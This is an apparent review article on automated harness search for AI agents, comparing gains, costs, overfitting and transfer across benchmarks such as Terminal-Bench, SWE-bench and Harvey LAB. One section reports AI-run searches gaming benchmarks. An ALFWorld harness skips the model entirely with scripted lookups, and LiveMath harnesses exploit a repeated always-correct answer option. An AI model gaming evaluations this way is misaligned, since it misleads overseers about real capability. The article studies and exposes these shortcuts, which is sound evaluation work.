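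Meta-Harness made its largest gain over a strong hand-designed method in text classification. That method, ACE, was the best of the starting harnesses. It collects written lessons from earlier examples and adds them to the prompt. The new harness beat ACE by an average of 7.7 points across three data sets and used less than a quarter as much added text (11,400 tokens against 50,800). Its accuracy was 16 points higher than ACE's in predicting criminal charges and 9 points higher in predicting diseases, but 2 points lower in predicting the ingredients of chemical reactions. On nine data sets that the search had never used, its advantage over ACE was 2.9 points.

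AutoSaddler's 9.6-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro is just as uneven. The training tasks came from one Python project and the test tasks from three other projects. The success rate rose by 17.4 points on Ansible (also Python), 5.5 on Flipt (Go) and 2.4 on Element-web (TypeScript). Weighted by the number of tasks, Ansible accounts for about 7 of the 9.6 points. Part of the gain may therefore be specific to Python projects, although three projects are too few to separate the effect of the language from other differences.

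To find which parts of their harness produced the gain, Lin and colleagues added each new component separately to the starting harness. Long-term memory alone raised the score by 5.6 points, the new tools by 3.3 and the middleware by 2.2. These gains add up to 11.1 points, but the complete harness gained only 7.3. Several components make the model recheck its finished work, so together they waste steps on repeated checks. The new system prompt alone lowered the score by 2.3 points, but this is only about two of the 89 tasks and could be noise.

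The same harness raised the Terminal-Bench scores of other models, by 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 at two other effort levels and by up to 10.1 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash. It helped less on different tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, it raised the success rate from 75.2% to 75.6%, which is two more repairs, though the agent used 12% fewer tokens.

Park and colleagues also ran Meta-Harness on their own benchmarks, with at least as many task runs as AutoSaddler. It gained 0.2 points on GAIA2 and 3.3 on Terminal-Bench but lost 2.0 on SWE-Bench Pro. They had to adapt it from single-file harnesses to whole code repositories, and a competitor's version of a method may understate how well it works, as happened with the poorly tuned AdamW baselines. Still, the result is a reason not to expect Meta-Harness's published gains on every new task.

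### What the searches cost

These searches take far more computation than Yang and colleagues' $20 searches. AutoSaddler's proposer and other helper agents cost an average of $14.56 per edit on GAIA2, or about $570 for the search's 39 edits. That excludes the runs that test the edits, which Park and colleagues describe as considerably more expensive. A GAIA2 run takes over three minutes and about 550,000 input tokens. AutoSaddler found its best harness after about 1,000 runs, or roughly 550 million input tokens, although much of this is conversation history that the model receives again at every step.

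The search by Lin and colleagues took ten rounds and about 32 hours. Each round included at least two attempts at each of the 89 tasks, for a total of at least 1,780 task runs.

### What the reported gains leave unmeasured

The 2026 scores in the table are average success rates for a single attempt. They don't show how many tasks the original harness would have solved with several attempts, or whether it would have matched the harness found by the search if given the computation used for the search. The next section covers tests with equal budgets and unseen tasks.

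On Terminal-Bench, Meta-Harness and Agentic Harness Engineering were scored on the same 89 tasks that guided their searches. Lee and colleagues defend this as standard practice for a benchmark that is too small and expensive to split, and they checked the winning harness for text copied from specific tasks. That check can catch memorised answers, but the winning harness may still have scored highest partly by luck, because the search picks the best of many noisy scores.

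The published margins of error are also too narrow for judging a search method. Park and colleagues ran each finished harness three times, so their margins reflect how much one harness's score varies between runs, but not how much the result would vary if the whole search were repeated. They repeated the GAIA2 search once, and on one group of 112 test tasks the harness from the second search scored 58.6%, compared with 60.7% for the harness from the first and 51.5% for the starting harness. The repeat supports the claim that AutoSaddler improves this agent, but two searches are too few to estimate how much results vary between searches.

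These gains also can't be expressed as an equivalent amount of training compute, because the developers of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 haven't published how much they used. The closest available comparison is GEPA's with GRPO, but it tests prompt search against a short round of extra training on narrow tasks rather than a larger model.

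## How much of the harness gain survives equal budgets and unseen tasks?

Reported gains from harness search could come from the extra attempts a search makes or from overfitting to its search set. In 2026, several studies checked for the effect of extra attempts by comparing search with simpler methods at a matched budget (the same computation and feedback), and checked for overfitting by testing on held-out tasks. In most of these studies, much of the gain disappeared.

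### Equal budgets on Terminal-Bench

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to use five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which repairs 28 of the benchmark's 89 command-line tasks. Every method started from the same harness, a single shell tool.

- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and then picks one.
- Sequential refinement gives each new attempt a summary of the previous one.
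- Harness search attempts every task once per round and revises one shared harness between rounds. The method was Agentic Harness Engineering.
- Per-task revision rewrites the harness after each attempt, separately for every task.

The comparison includes runs with and without access to the benchmark's tests. Access lets each method learn which attempts succeeded; otherwise, the model has to judge its own work. The table shows averages for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

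| Method | Without tests | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Harness search | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Per-task revision | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

Without tests, harness search finished slightly below its starting point. GPT-5.4 fell from 75.3% to 69.7%, while the other two models gained a little. With tests, harness search gained 2.1 points and parallel sampling gained 14.4.

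However, the 82.0% for parallel sampling is effectively a pass@5 score, while the 69.7% for the searched harness comes from a single attempt with no selection. When tests are available, parallel sampling returns a passing attempt if any of the five passes, so its pass@1 and pass@5 columns are identical. At pass@5, harness search still trails parallel sampling, but by 3 points (79.0% against 82.0%) instead of 12.3.

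Outside a benchmark, there is often no test to pick out the right answer, so the first column is the better guide to everyday use. Sampling leads by 4.9 points in that column. But sampling needs five attempts on every future task, so matching budgets over 89 tasks undervalues a harness that would later be used on thousands, provided it helps on those tasks too.

The search was also more limited than in the original experiments. It used 445 runs, from five rounds with one attempt per task, while Lin and colleagues used at least 1,780. Wang and colleagues switched off the component that looks for existing harnesses online, because it could import solutions already fitted to the benchmark. That makes sense for measuring what feedback alone can achieve, but it means they did not test the full method. Each model also had to revise its own harness, so GPT-5.4 mini had no stronger model to propose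 changes.

A larger budget changed little. With ten rounds on Claude Opus 4.6, harness search with tests rose from 73.0% to 73.6% pass@1, and parallel sampling from 84.8% to 88.7%. Per-task revision solved 94.4% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, versus 93.1% for sequential refinement, a difference of about one task. These figures exclude the resources used to edit the harness, which favours the two methods that edit it.

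There may also have been less room for improvement, since GPT-5.4 started at about 75% on the repaired benchmark, compared with 69.7% in the experiments by Lin and colleagues on version 2.0. The repairs dealt with outdated dependencies, tight resource limits and instructions that didn't match the tests. Before the repairs, a search could have adapted the harness to work around some of these faults. Small differences in the table are also unreliable, because GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4% and 56.9% in two measurements with the same starting harness.

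### Held-out tasks from the same benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested whether a searched harness helps on new tasks by splitting Terminal-Bench into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing the best harness and 34 for the final test. The average score on the 34 test tasks was 63.2% both before and after the search. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. With ten rounds of search, Opus 4.6 lost 0.3 points.

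Wang and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that the search overfits severely. The search seems more likely to have found little than to have memorised its tasks. It had gained only about 2 points on the tasks it was allowed to use, so there was little to lose on unseen ones. Many of its edits were also general advice, such as producing a first version early, copying fragile files before changing them and checking the requirements before finishing. Wang and colleagues say these edits were sensible, but that a core of hard tasks remained out of reach because the model couldn't do the reasoning.

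The per-task revisions did include memorised details. For a task that involved building a compiler, the revised harness specified the exact version of a tool to install, and for another task it listed facts about the data set. Such details are reasonable when the harness only has to solve that one task, but they don't help with the next one.

The held-out test is also small. Each of its 34 tasks is worth 2.9 points, so the test could easily miss a true gain of 2 or 3 points, and 10 tasks are too few to choose reliably between five harnesses. Park and colleagues did find a large gain on held-out Terminal-Bench tasks, but they started from a much weaker harness and ended barely ahead of one that engineers had improved by hand. The two studies are compatible if search mostly repairs weak harnesses and adds little to adequate ones.

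### Splitting a gain into its sources

In *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026), Ding, Lu and colleagues provide stronger evidence of overfitting, because they look inside the new harness for it. They divide each gain on the search set into three parts by testing two extra harnesses. One is the original harness with as much computation per task as the new one uses, for example through repeated attempts and a vote. The other is the new harness with every detected shortcut disabled. If S is the score on the search set, then

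- test-time scaling = S(original with extra computation) − S(original)
- overfitting = S(new) − S(new without shortcuts)
- remainder = S(new without shortcuts) − S(original with extra computation)

One search with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, raised its score on 48 software repairs by 27.1 points, or 13 repairs. Disabling a shortcut lost three of those repairs, and extra computation let the original harness make three more. Subtracting both from the gain leaves seven repairs, or 54% of it.

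An AI agent looks for the shortcuts, and a person reviews its decisions about what to disable and how to match the computation. Some shortcuts will go unnoticed or be too entangled with useful code to remove, so the overfitting figure is a minimum and the remaining gain is a maximum.

Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method. The search methods were Meta-Harness, Agentic Harness Engineering and SkillOpt, which edits only a written set of instructions. In 21 combinations the gain on the search set was statistically significant. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of it and test-time scaling for 14%, which leaves 32%. Averaging their results by benchmark gives a very uneven picture:

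| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting | Test-time scaling | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (creative associations) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

ALFWorld and LiveMath account for 13 of the 21 results and nearly all of the overfitting. The 54% therefore reflects the choice of benchmarks as much as harness search, and it could have been much lower or higher with different benchmarks.

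The most extreme case is ALFWorld, where an agent must find objects in a simulated home and clean, heat or move them. Meta-Harness, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the proposer, improved the harness for a model with only 0.8 billion parameters. The harness grew from 66 lines of code to 503, and the success rate on the search set rose from zero to 100%. The new harness never called the model. It recognised each task by its wording, looked up where such objects usually are and followed a fixed sequence of steps.

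This program also solved 93.3% of the held-out games, including types of task not used in the search. For instance, the search games involved no cooling, yet the program goes to the fridge whenever a task contains the word "cool". Ding and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.8 may have had prior knowledge of the benchmark. A large model had written a program that didn't need the small model, but a held-out test alone would have made the program look like an excellent harness for the small model.

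Whether to call this overfitting depends on what the harness is for. A company whose tasks always have the same form might gladly replace a model with 503 lines of code that cost almost nothing to run. But the result doesn't show how capable the small model can become, and the program would probably fail if someone phrased the tasks differently.

All three search methods exploited a flaw in LiveMath. In 21 of its 35 search questions, one option is that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proven, and this option is always right. Meta-Harness wrote code to pick it automatically, while the other two methods added instructions to favour it. The same option appears in 53 of the 124 held-out questions and is always right there too. With the harness from Meta-Harness, the 0.8-billion-parameter model got all 53 right but only 22 of the other 71, or 31%. Its overall held-out score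 of 60% therefore greatly overstates its mathematical ability.

On CREATE, which rewards many varied answers, the searches mostly increased the number of model calls. One harness for Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20 calls per question, and the original harness recovered 49% of the gain when given the same computation. For Claude Opus 4.8, Agentic Harness Engineering raised the average number of calls from 1.04 to 2.46, and extra computation explained 75% of the gain. The comparison used three calls, slightly more than the new harness, so the 75% may be a little too high.

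SWE-bench Verified has the largest remainder. The harness for Qwen3-4B warns the model when an edit has not changed any file, which would help in any programming project. It also warns against patches that add 12 or more lines, a threshold taken from the repairs in the search set. Ding and colleagues treated this second warning as a shortcut and disabled it. They found no shortcut in the harness for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where the main improvement handles replies that the program can't parse, and 94% of that harness's gain was remainder.

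A harness with a large remainder may still not help on new tasks. Two other SWE-bench harnesses, for Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3-Coder-30B, had a remainder of 100% but did worse than the original harness on 50 held-out repairs. They had gained only four and six repairs on the search set. The method does not correct for luck, so gains from a few lucky runs during the search count towards the remainder.

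Excluding ALFWorld, the held-out gain was smaller than the search-set gain in 13 of 15 cases and less than half as large in eight. In four cases the new harness did worse than the original. Choosing the winner on separate validation tasks helped Meta-Harness somewhat, raising the average held-out score by 8.5 points on SWE-bench and 0.8 on LiveMath. Across all four benchmarks, it improved the result in 10 of 16 cases and worsened it in six. Separate validation can't correct a flaw like LiveMath's repeated option, because the validation questions have it too.

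### Simple searches against elaborate ones

Even when a search finds something useful, the search method may contribute little to the result. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares elaborate systems for rewriting programs with two simple methods. The first samples many independent programs from a language model and keeps the best. The second prompts the model for more programs after showing it a random selection of earlier ones that ran successfully.

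One experiment tested ways to search for harnesses that help GPT-4.1 nano, a small and now outdated model, answer questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. It compared two elaborate methods, ShinkaEvolve and the one from *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, with 50 independent proposals. The 2024 questions guided the search and the 2025 questions tested the result. The accuracy of all three methods fell by more than 10% between the two years. Harder questions probably explain part of the drop, because the accuracy of a plain majority vote, which involves no search, also fell by about 5%.

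On the 2025 questions, the majority vote beat every harness from these searches. Across ten repeats of each test, a run of ShinkaEvolve's harness had a 49% chance of beating a run of the best independent proposal. Gideoni and colleagues blame the small, noisy question sets used to choose a winner. When they retested the promising candidates on more runs, the independent proposals produced a harness that matched but did not beat a vote over ten answers.

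Gideoni and colleagues' experiments on mathematical bounds suggest that the search space matters more than the search method. With $20 per problem, a simple method that builds on earlier programs matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems. For one of these problems, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem to let programs explore a wider class of functions, and all the methods they tested reached 0.3482. The searches benefited from this reformulation, but it came from experts. The search space had also mattered more than the search method in architecture search.

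*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, which compared 30 harnesses for mathematical discovery across four models and three problems. Here the harness decides which earlier program the model should try to improve next. The baseline always chooses the best program so far. For a given problem and model, every method had the same number of model calls. The test produced more than 3.1 million model outputs.

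None of the harnesses beat the baseline reliably. The best one picks at random from all earlier programs 20% of the time. Its p-value was 0.023, which would be unlikely by chance if it were the only harness tested. But in 30 independent tests, there is about an even chance that luck alone would produce at least one p-value that low. Correcting for the number of tests raised the p-value to 0.678. The full versions of the code-evolving system OpenEvolve ranked last.

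Gupta and colleagues ran each harness only five times per problem and model, so they could have missed a small advantage. Some harnesses did help on particular problems, which suggests choosing a harness during the run instead of in advance. They simulated this with their stored results, using the same idea as successive halving. Twelve runs start with different harnesses. Five continue after the first quarter, two after the halfway point, and one after the third quarter. This takes (12 + 5 + 2 + 1) × 0.25 = 5 full runs. The average score was 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five full runs of the baseline.

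About 87% of this 1.4-point gain comes from one geometry problem, the Heilbronn triangle, and the smallest model's result on that problem accounts for more than 60% of the gain. On the other two problems, choosing harnesses during the run hardly made a difference.

### Games in which revising the harness helped

Wang and colleagues also found a setting in which revising the harness clearly worked. In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays unfamiliar games on a grid of coloured cells and has to discover the rules and the goal for itself. The score for each completed level is

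min(1.15, (human actions / model's actions)²)

A model that needs twice as many actions as a person on a level gets a quarter of the human score for that level, and later levels count for more.

Wang and colleagues started from VISTA, a harness by Qiushi Han and colleagues that gives the model screenshots, tools to inspect them and notes it can update. They tested three versions on the 25 public games: one without the notes, one with them, and one that also lets the model write its own tools, instructions and hooks as it plays. Each game had a limit of 2,000 actions.

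| Harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own coding harness | 44.3 | 4.6 |
| VISTA without notes | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| VISTA with notes | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| VISTA, model can extend the harness | 77.5 | 38.2 |

One game shows why the tools helped. GPT-5.6 Terra misjudged the size of the symbols on the screen and couldn't compare them reliably. With notes alone, it kept guessing combinations and had finished one of six levels after 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it made one that read the symbols pixel by pixel and another that checked whether two symbols matched after rotation or reflection. It then finished all six levels in 256 actions.

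The average gains of 34 points for Opus 4.8 and 17 for Terra are too large to be luck, but results for single games vary widely. In one game, Terra scored 71.8 without notes, 8.8 with notes and 100 with the full set of tools. The scoring rule also magnifies gains in efficiency. Terra's score rose by 12.3 points from the version with notes to the full version, although the average number of levels it completed rose only from 4.6 to 4.8 out of 7.3.

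The methods had the same limit on game actions, but their computation was not held equal. Opus 4.8 ran its own tools about 132 times per game and Terra about 197 times, and these runs did not count towards the limit. The official scoring does not count them either, so the scores are legitimate, but they do not show that revising the harness is the best use of a given amount of computation.

EdgeBench gives a stricter comparison. In its game tasks, the model writes and improves a program that plays a complex game, such as NetHack or a theme-park simulator. Each method had 12 hours, including any time spent revising the harness. Revising the harness produced a higher average score than refining the game program in a fixed harness, at 54.7 versus 48.3 for Opus 4.8 and 49.8 versus 45.9 for GPT-5.4. It scored higher in seven of the ten comparisons (five games, each with two models).

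In both benchmarks, the model revises the harness for one game while playing it. This does not produce a general harness, so the gains are weak evidence of whether a searched harness transfers to other tasks. They do suggest that revision is more worthwhile in long games, which give frequent feedback and let a tool written early save effort hundreds of times. A Terminal-Bench task may end before a new tool saves more effort than it took to write.

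A better model can also make the extra tools unnecessary. Wang and colleagues note that VISTA's developers report perfect scores on all 25 public games with Claude Opus 5, using the version with notes.

### Searches designed to generalise

If overfitting is the problem, a search could include safeguards against it, as the one in *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) does. That search can change any part of the harness, but it limits how many edits a candidate may combine, and the limit tightens as the search proceeds. Before any test, a language model rejects edits that mention particular tasks or answers. The proposer also receives a record of what earlier edits achieved and has to consider removing components that have stopped helping.

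A candidate can replace the current harness only if its score is no lower than the best so far minus a noise margin, δ. The search estimates δ beforehand by running the unchanged starting harness several times. If the candidate gains more than δ over the current harness, its cost must also satisfy

ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ΔS

where ΔC is the relative increase in tokens, ΔS is the gain in score, and β₀ and β₁ are constants fixed in advance. A larger gain can therefore justify a larger increase in cost.

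Xia and colleagues compared RRSI with four other methods, including the recent TTHE and HarnessX. Every method used Claude Opus 4.8 and searched on 120 legal tasks from the benchmark Harvey LAB. The researchers then tested each harness on 40 other Harvey LAB tasks and on three other benchmarks of professional work (JobBench, GDPval and APEX-Agents).

| Method | Search set | Held-out Harvey LAB tasks | Average of three other benchmarks |
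|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

All five methods gained about 2 points on held-out tasks from the same benchmark, so their improvements were not just memorised answers. On the other benchmarks, RRSI gained almost 4 points, though it had gained the least on the search set, while the other four methods ended within 2 points of the starting harness. The comparison with Meta-Harness is less likely to suffer from a poor implementation of the rival method, because Meta-Harness's first author, Yoonho Lee, is also an author of the RRSI paper.

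The RRSI harness uses 55% more tokens per task than the starting harness (2.42 million against 1.56 million), and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the extra computation accounts for part of the improvement. They do not compare the RRSI harness with repeated attempts in the starting harness using the same amount of computation, which is the comparison that harness search failed on Terminal-Bench. But extra tokens alone are not enough, since the same search without the safeguards produced a harness that used 3.80 million tokens and averaged only 40.3 on the other benchmarks.

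In engineering design, where simulators grade the results and an answer's style can't affect its score, RRSI gained 4.9 points on the benchmark used for the search and 4.3 on a different one. Transfer was weaker in programming. With Claude Opus 4.8, the score rose by 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench, which guided the search, and by 1.8 on SWE-bench Verified, or nine more repairs out of 500. In a separate search with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the gains were 14.1 and 2.2 points. Even with safeguards against overfitting, the gain on the search benchmark was three to six times as large as the gain on unseen programming tasks.

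## Can a better harness lift a small model to the level of a larger one?

Small models cost less to run than large ones, so a harness that made a small model perform as well as a large one would save money on every task. Kim and colleagues ran each system up to 128 times per task to see whether a small model catches up by elicitation (succeeding more often on tasks it can already solve sometimes) or by expansion (solving new ones).

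### How the comparison worked

They compared the harness that Meta-Harness found with the original one and with a stronger reference in the original harness.

| Tasks | Model | Stronger reference | Test tasks | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | 412 | 64 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | 300 | 128 |
| AppWorld (operating simulated apps) | GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 168 | 128 |

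The numbers in the model names are parameter counts in billions. On AppWorld, both systems have the same weights, and the reference only reasons for longer (up to two hours per attempt instead of 40 minutes), so that row compares the effect of a harness to that of extra reasoning time rather than extra training.

HotpotQA normally requires an exact match, so "Marcy Playground was formed first" counts as wrong if the reference answer is "Marcy Playground". Under that rule, Qwen3-32B scored below Qwen3-8B because it tends to answer in sentences. Kim and colleagues switched to a scorer that accepts a correct answer inside a longer one, and Qwen3-32B again scored higher. Under exact matching, a harness that only made answers shorter could have seemed to close the gap between the models. Kim and colleagues also fixed a similar fault in AppWorld.

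### More reliable, or able to do more?

The text-classification tasks are diagnosing a disease from symptoms (Symptom2Disease), predicting criminal charges (LawBench) and predicting the ingredients of a chemical reaction (USPTO). The original harness puts labelled examples in the prompt. The optimised harness builds a memory from the same examples and retrieves the relevant parts for each case.

| Data set | Measure | 20B, original harness | 20B, optimised harness | 120B, original harness |
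|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom2Disease | pass@1 | 82.1% | 84.7% | 85.1% |
| | pass@64 | 95.8% | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| LawBench | pass@1 | 18.9% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| | pass@64 | 53% | 56% | 60% |
| USPTO | pass@1 | 6.3% | 9.6% | 16.9% |
| | pass@64 | 28% | 32% | 35% |

On LawBench the small model beats the large one by 16.05 points on a single attempt. The lead is gone by the eleventh attempt, and after 64 the small model trails by 4 points.

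The optimised harness mostly helped the 20B model succeed more often on cases it could already solve. With the original harness, the model solved 53 of the 100 LawBench cases at least once. With the optimised harness, it solved 49 of these again, failed on the other four and solved seven new ones. The 49 cases solved with both harnesses account for 21 of the 25 points gained at pass@1.

The 20B model with its new harness is the better choice for someone who asks once and can't check the answer, because it succeeds on 44% of single attempts, against 28%. Coverage (the share of tasks solved at least once) matters more than single-attempt success if a checker can pick out the right answer, or if successful runs will be used as training data.

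However, coverage after 64 attempts is a poor measure when there are few possible answers. Symptom2Disease has 22 possible diagnoses, so random guessing would find the right one at least once in 64 tries in 95% of cases (1 − (21/22)^64), about as often as each of the three systems did. The LawBench and USPTO figures are more informative because those tasks need open-ended answers.

Even there, part of the 120B model's lead in coverage may come from its more varied prompts. The models ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their output, so attempts differ mainly because the examples differ. The original harness draws new examples at random for each attempt. When Kim and colleagues reused one memory for all 64 attempts, the optimised harness's coverage on LawBench fell from 56% to 53%, while pass@1 barely changed.

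A better harness can also improve the large model. On LawBench, an optimised harness raised the 120B model's pass@1 from 28.0% to 38.7%, which cut the small model's lead from 16 points to about 5. The 120B model's coverage fell from 60% to 59%.

### Why interaction can widen the range

Small models did better against larger ones on HotpotQA and AppWorld. Two separate searches each produced a harness that let Qwen3-8B beat Qwen3-32B at pass@1 on HotpotQA, and with one of them it was still ahead at pass@128. GPT-OSS-20B in its optimised harness solved 89.0% of 300 HotpotQA questions within 128 attempts each, compared with 85.3% for the 120B model in the original harness, a difference of 11 questions. In the same comparison on AppWorld, the 120B model solved one more task than the 20B model within 64 attempts.

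A likely reason is that these tasks supply new information as the model works. In HotpotQA, each search query determines what the model reads next, whereas in text classification a harness can only change the instructions and examples around a fixed input. The chance of success on a HotpotQA question is roughly the chance of finding the right passage times the chance of answering correctly once it is found. Suppose a model answers correctly 95% of the time when it has the passage, but its harness finds the passage once in 1,000 attempts. The model would then have only about a 6% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. With a harness that always finds the passage, it would have a 95% chance on the first attempt. The question about the producer of *Blow Out* was such a case.

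Research on training also supports this explanation, though only indirectly, because it changes the model's weights rather than its harness. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage while varying both the number of attempts and the number of rounds of interaction with the environment. Earlier studies of static mathematics problems had found that reinforcement learning raises pass@1, but that the untrained model catches up when both get enough attempts. With tool use, the trained agent's lead instead grew with more attempts. Interaction isn't enough by itself, however, since supervised fine-tuning on the same data reduced coverage.

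### The hard tasks

Both benchmarks label their tasks by difficulty, and the overall scores hide a weakness on the hard ones.

| Hard tasks only | Original harness | Optimised harnesses | Stronger reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, pass@128 | 70.7% | 70.7–73.2% | 78.0% |
| AppWorld, pass@128 | 82.5% | 88.9–92.1% | 92.1% |

No selected harness beat its reference on the hard tasks at any number of attempts. On AppWorld, though, optimising the harness widened the range of hard tasks solved. The percentages are consistent with a set of 63 hard tasks, of which the original harness solved 52, the optimised ones 56 to 58, and the high-effort reference 58. The optimised harnesses therefore recovered most or all of the gain from longer reasoning.

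The search added almost nothing on HotpotQA. The percentages are consistent with a set of 41 hard questions, of which the small model solved 29 before the search and 29 or 30 after it, while the larger model solved 32. A gap of two or three questions is weak evidence that the larger model is better. All 40 candidates from one search scored below Qwen3-32B on these questions, but they are not 40 independent confirmations because they were all tested on the same questions and compared with the same reference run.

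Kim and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by repeating the search with more hard questions in the search set. Pass@1 on the hard test questions rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, nearly level with Qwen3-32B's 59.5%. Coverage stayed at 73.2%, so the new harness solved the same number of hard questions but solved them more often.

Looser limits didn't help either. Average coverage over all 300 questions was 87.2% with 12 model calls and 12 searches per question, compared with 87.8% with four calls and two searches. The difference is well within the variation between searches.

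### What happened on new data sets

The optimised text-classification harness did badly outside the data sets it was built for. Kim and colleagues tested it and the original harness on three others, FiNER (labelling numbers in financial reports), GoEmotions (identifying emotions in short texts) and Banking77 (identifying what a bank's customer wants), and gave both harnesses labelled examples from the new data. At pass@64 the optimised harness scored 6, 8 and 11.3 points below the original, respectively. It was slightly ahead at pass@1 on FiNER and GoEmotions, but it lost that lead by the second attempt.

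Random guessing distorts the 64-attempt figures here too, especially on FiNER, but the optimised harness is already behind after four attempts:

| Data set | Original harness, pass@4 | Optimised harness, pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| FiNER | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| GoEmotions | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| Banking77 | 89.7% | 79.3% |

The drop on Banking77 comes from how the harness's code picks a prompt template, which it does by counting the labels and measuring their average length. Banking77 has many short labels, so it gets a template that allows several answers at once. That template suits LawBench, where a defendant can face several charges, but Banking77 accepts exactly one label per query. For a customer who wrote "I need a new card and I live in the United States", one run returned both "order physical card" and "country support", when only "country support" was correct.

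### Routine office work

A narrow harness is less of a problem if the task never changes. Yang and colleagues chose business tasks that they expected to change little, and found much larger gains. They adapted a harness for each pairing of task and small model, and compared the results with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro in a generic harness.

| Task | Gemma 4 26B, before → after | Qwen3-Coder 30B, before → after | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
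|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing attendance records | 91.7% → 95.7% | 23.7% → 73.7% | 96.5% |
| Approving budget requests | 75.0% → 98.3% | 61.0% → 79.3% | 97.3% |
| Sending stock alerts | 5.0% → 58.9% | 9.4% → 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Finding anomalies in sensor data | 5.0% → 99.4% | 1.1% → 93.9% | 98.9% |
| Writing website tests | 9.9% → 98.1% | 31.4% → 93.6% | 85.7% |
| Administering a shopping site | 1.1% → 45.6% | 1.1% → 24.4% | 76.7% |
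| Restructuring code | 32.2% → 65.0% | 60.6% → 62.2% | 86.1% |
| Average | 31.4% → 80.2% | 26.9% → 74.8% | 89.7% |

A third model, Ministral 3 8B, rose from 9.5% to 25.0% on average. Across the three models, 16 of the 21 pairings improved significantly and seven closed the gap to Gemini. The adapted Gemma reached 89% of Gemini's average score at 4% of the cost per task, and took 135 seconds per task instead of 181.

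Some starting scores are so low that the generic harness must have been a large part of the problem. On the sensor task, Gemma could evidently do the analysis already, since its score rose from 5.0% to 99.4% after the search replaced an unwieldy database tool, cut the available tools from more than 40 to seven, and added the database's table-naming convention to the prompt.

All the models were tested on the same tasks, but only the small models had their harnesses adapted. With its generic harness, Gemini scored 13 to 14 points below the maximum on stock alerts and website tests, so adapting its harness might have restored its lead. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the proposer, so the small models were following procedures and using tools written by the model they were compared with. Using a large model this way is a sensible way to save money, since the developer pays for its planning once instead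 of on every task, but it still requires the large model.

The gains also depend on how repetitive the task is. Yang and colleagues measured this by recording the sequence of tools that the large model used in each run and calculating how much the sequences differed. The more they differed, the lower the small models scored after adaptation, with a rank correlation of −0.96 across the seven tasks. Because the tasks could also differ in other ways, the researchers built versions of the attendance and budget tasks with fewer or more distinct workflows. Average accuracy after adaptation fell from 89.1% in the least varied versions to 68.0% in the most varied.

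The model also has to be good enough to begin with. Gemma gained 48.8 points on average and Ministral only 15.5. Ministral stayed at zero on stock alerts and sensor data, where no harness the search found could make up for what the model lacked. The adaptations didn't carry over cleanly between models, because each model makes different mistakes. Qwen3-Coder sometimes wrote tool calls in the wrong format, for instance, while Ministral struggled with the file editor. A company that changes its small model would have to run the search again.

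### Legal documents

Hugging Face's *Don't Train the Model, Evolve the Harness* (2026) reports a similar experiment on longer professional work. It applied the Meta-Harness loop to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model, on Harvey LAB, where an agent reads a set of legal documents and drafts a memo, contract or list of issues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checks the draft against a long list of criteria. On 100 held-out tasks, the share of criteria met rose from 63.4% to 80.1%, and the share of tasks with every criterion met rose from zero to 5%.

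Much of the gain came from recovering work the model had already done. It often wrote a sound analysis but saved it under the wrong name or in the wrong folder, so the judge couldn't find it. In other runs it wrote a long document in several pieces, and the file tool overwrote each piece with the next. One proposed fix reassembled the pieces from the record of the run. On two stored drafts, this raised the share of criteria met from 47% to 92% and from 39% to 91%, with no further output from the model.

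The article places the result between Claude Sonnet 4.6 (5.4% of tasks fully correct) and Claude Opus 4.6 (4.2%). Those two scores come from separately published results rather than runs on the same 100 tasks, and Hugging Face had deliberately included some of the hardest cases in its own test. The ranking is also uncertain because five successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The rise in criteria met is much stronger evidence that the harness helped, but it does not show how the closed models would have done with the same file-handling fixes.

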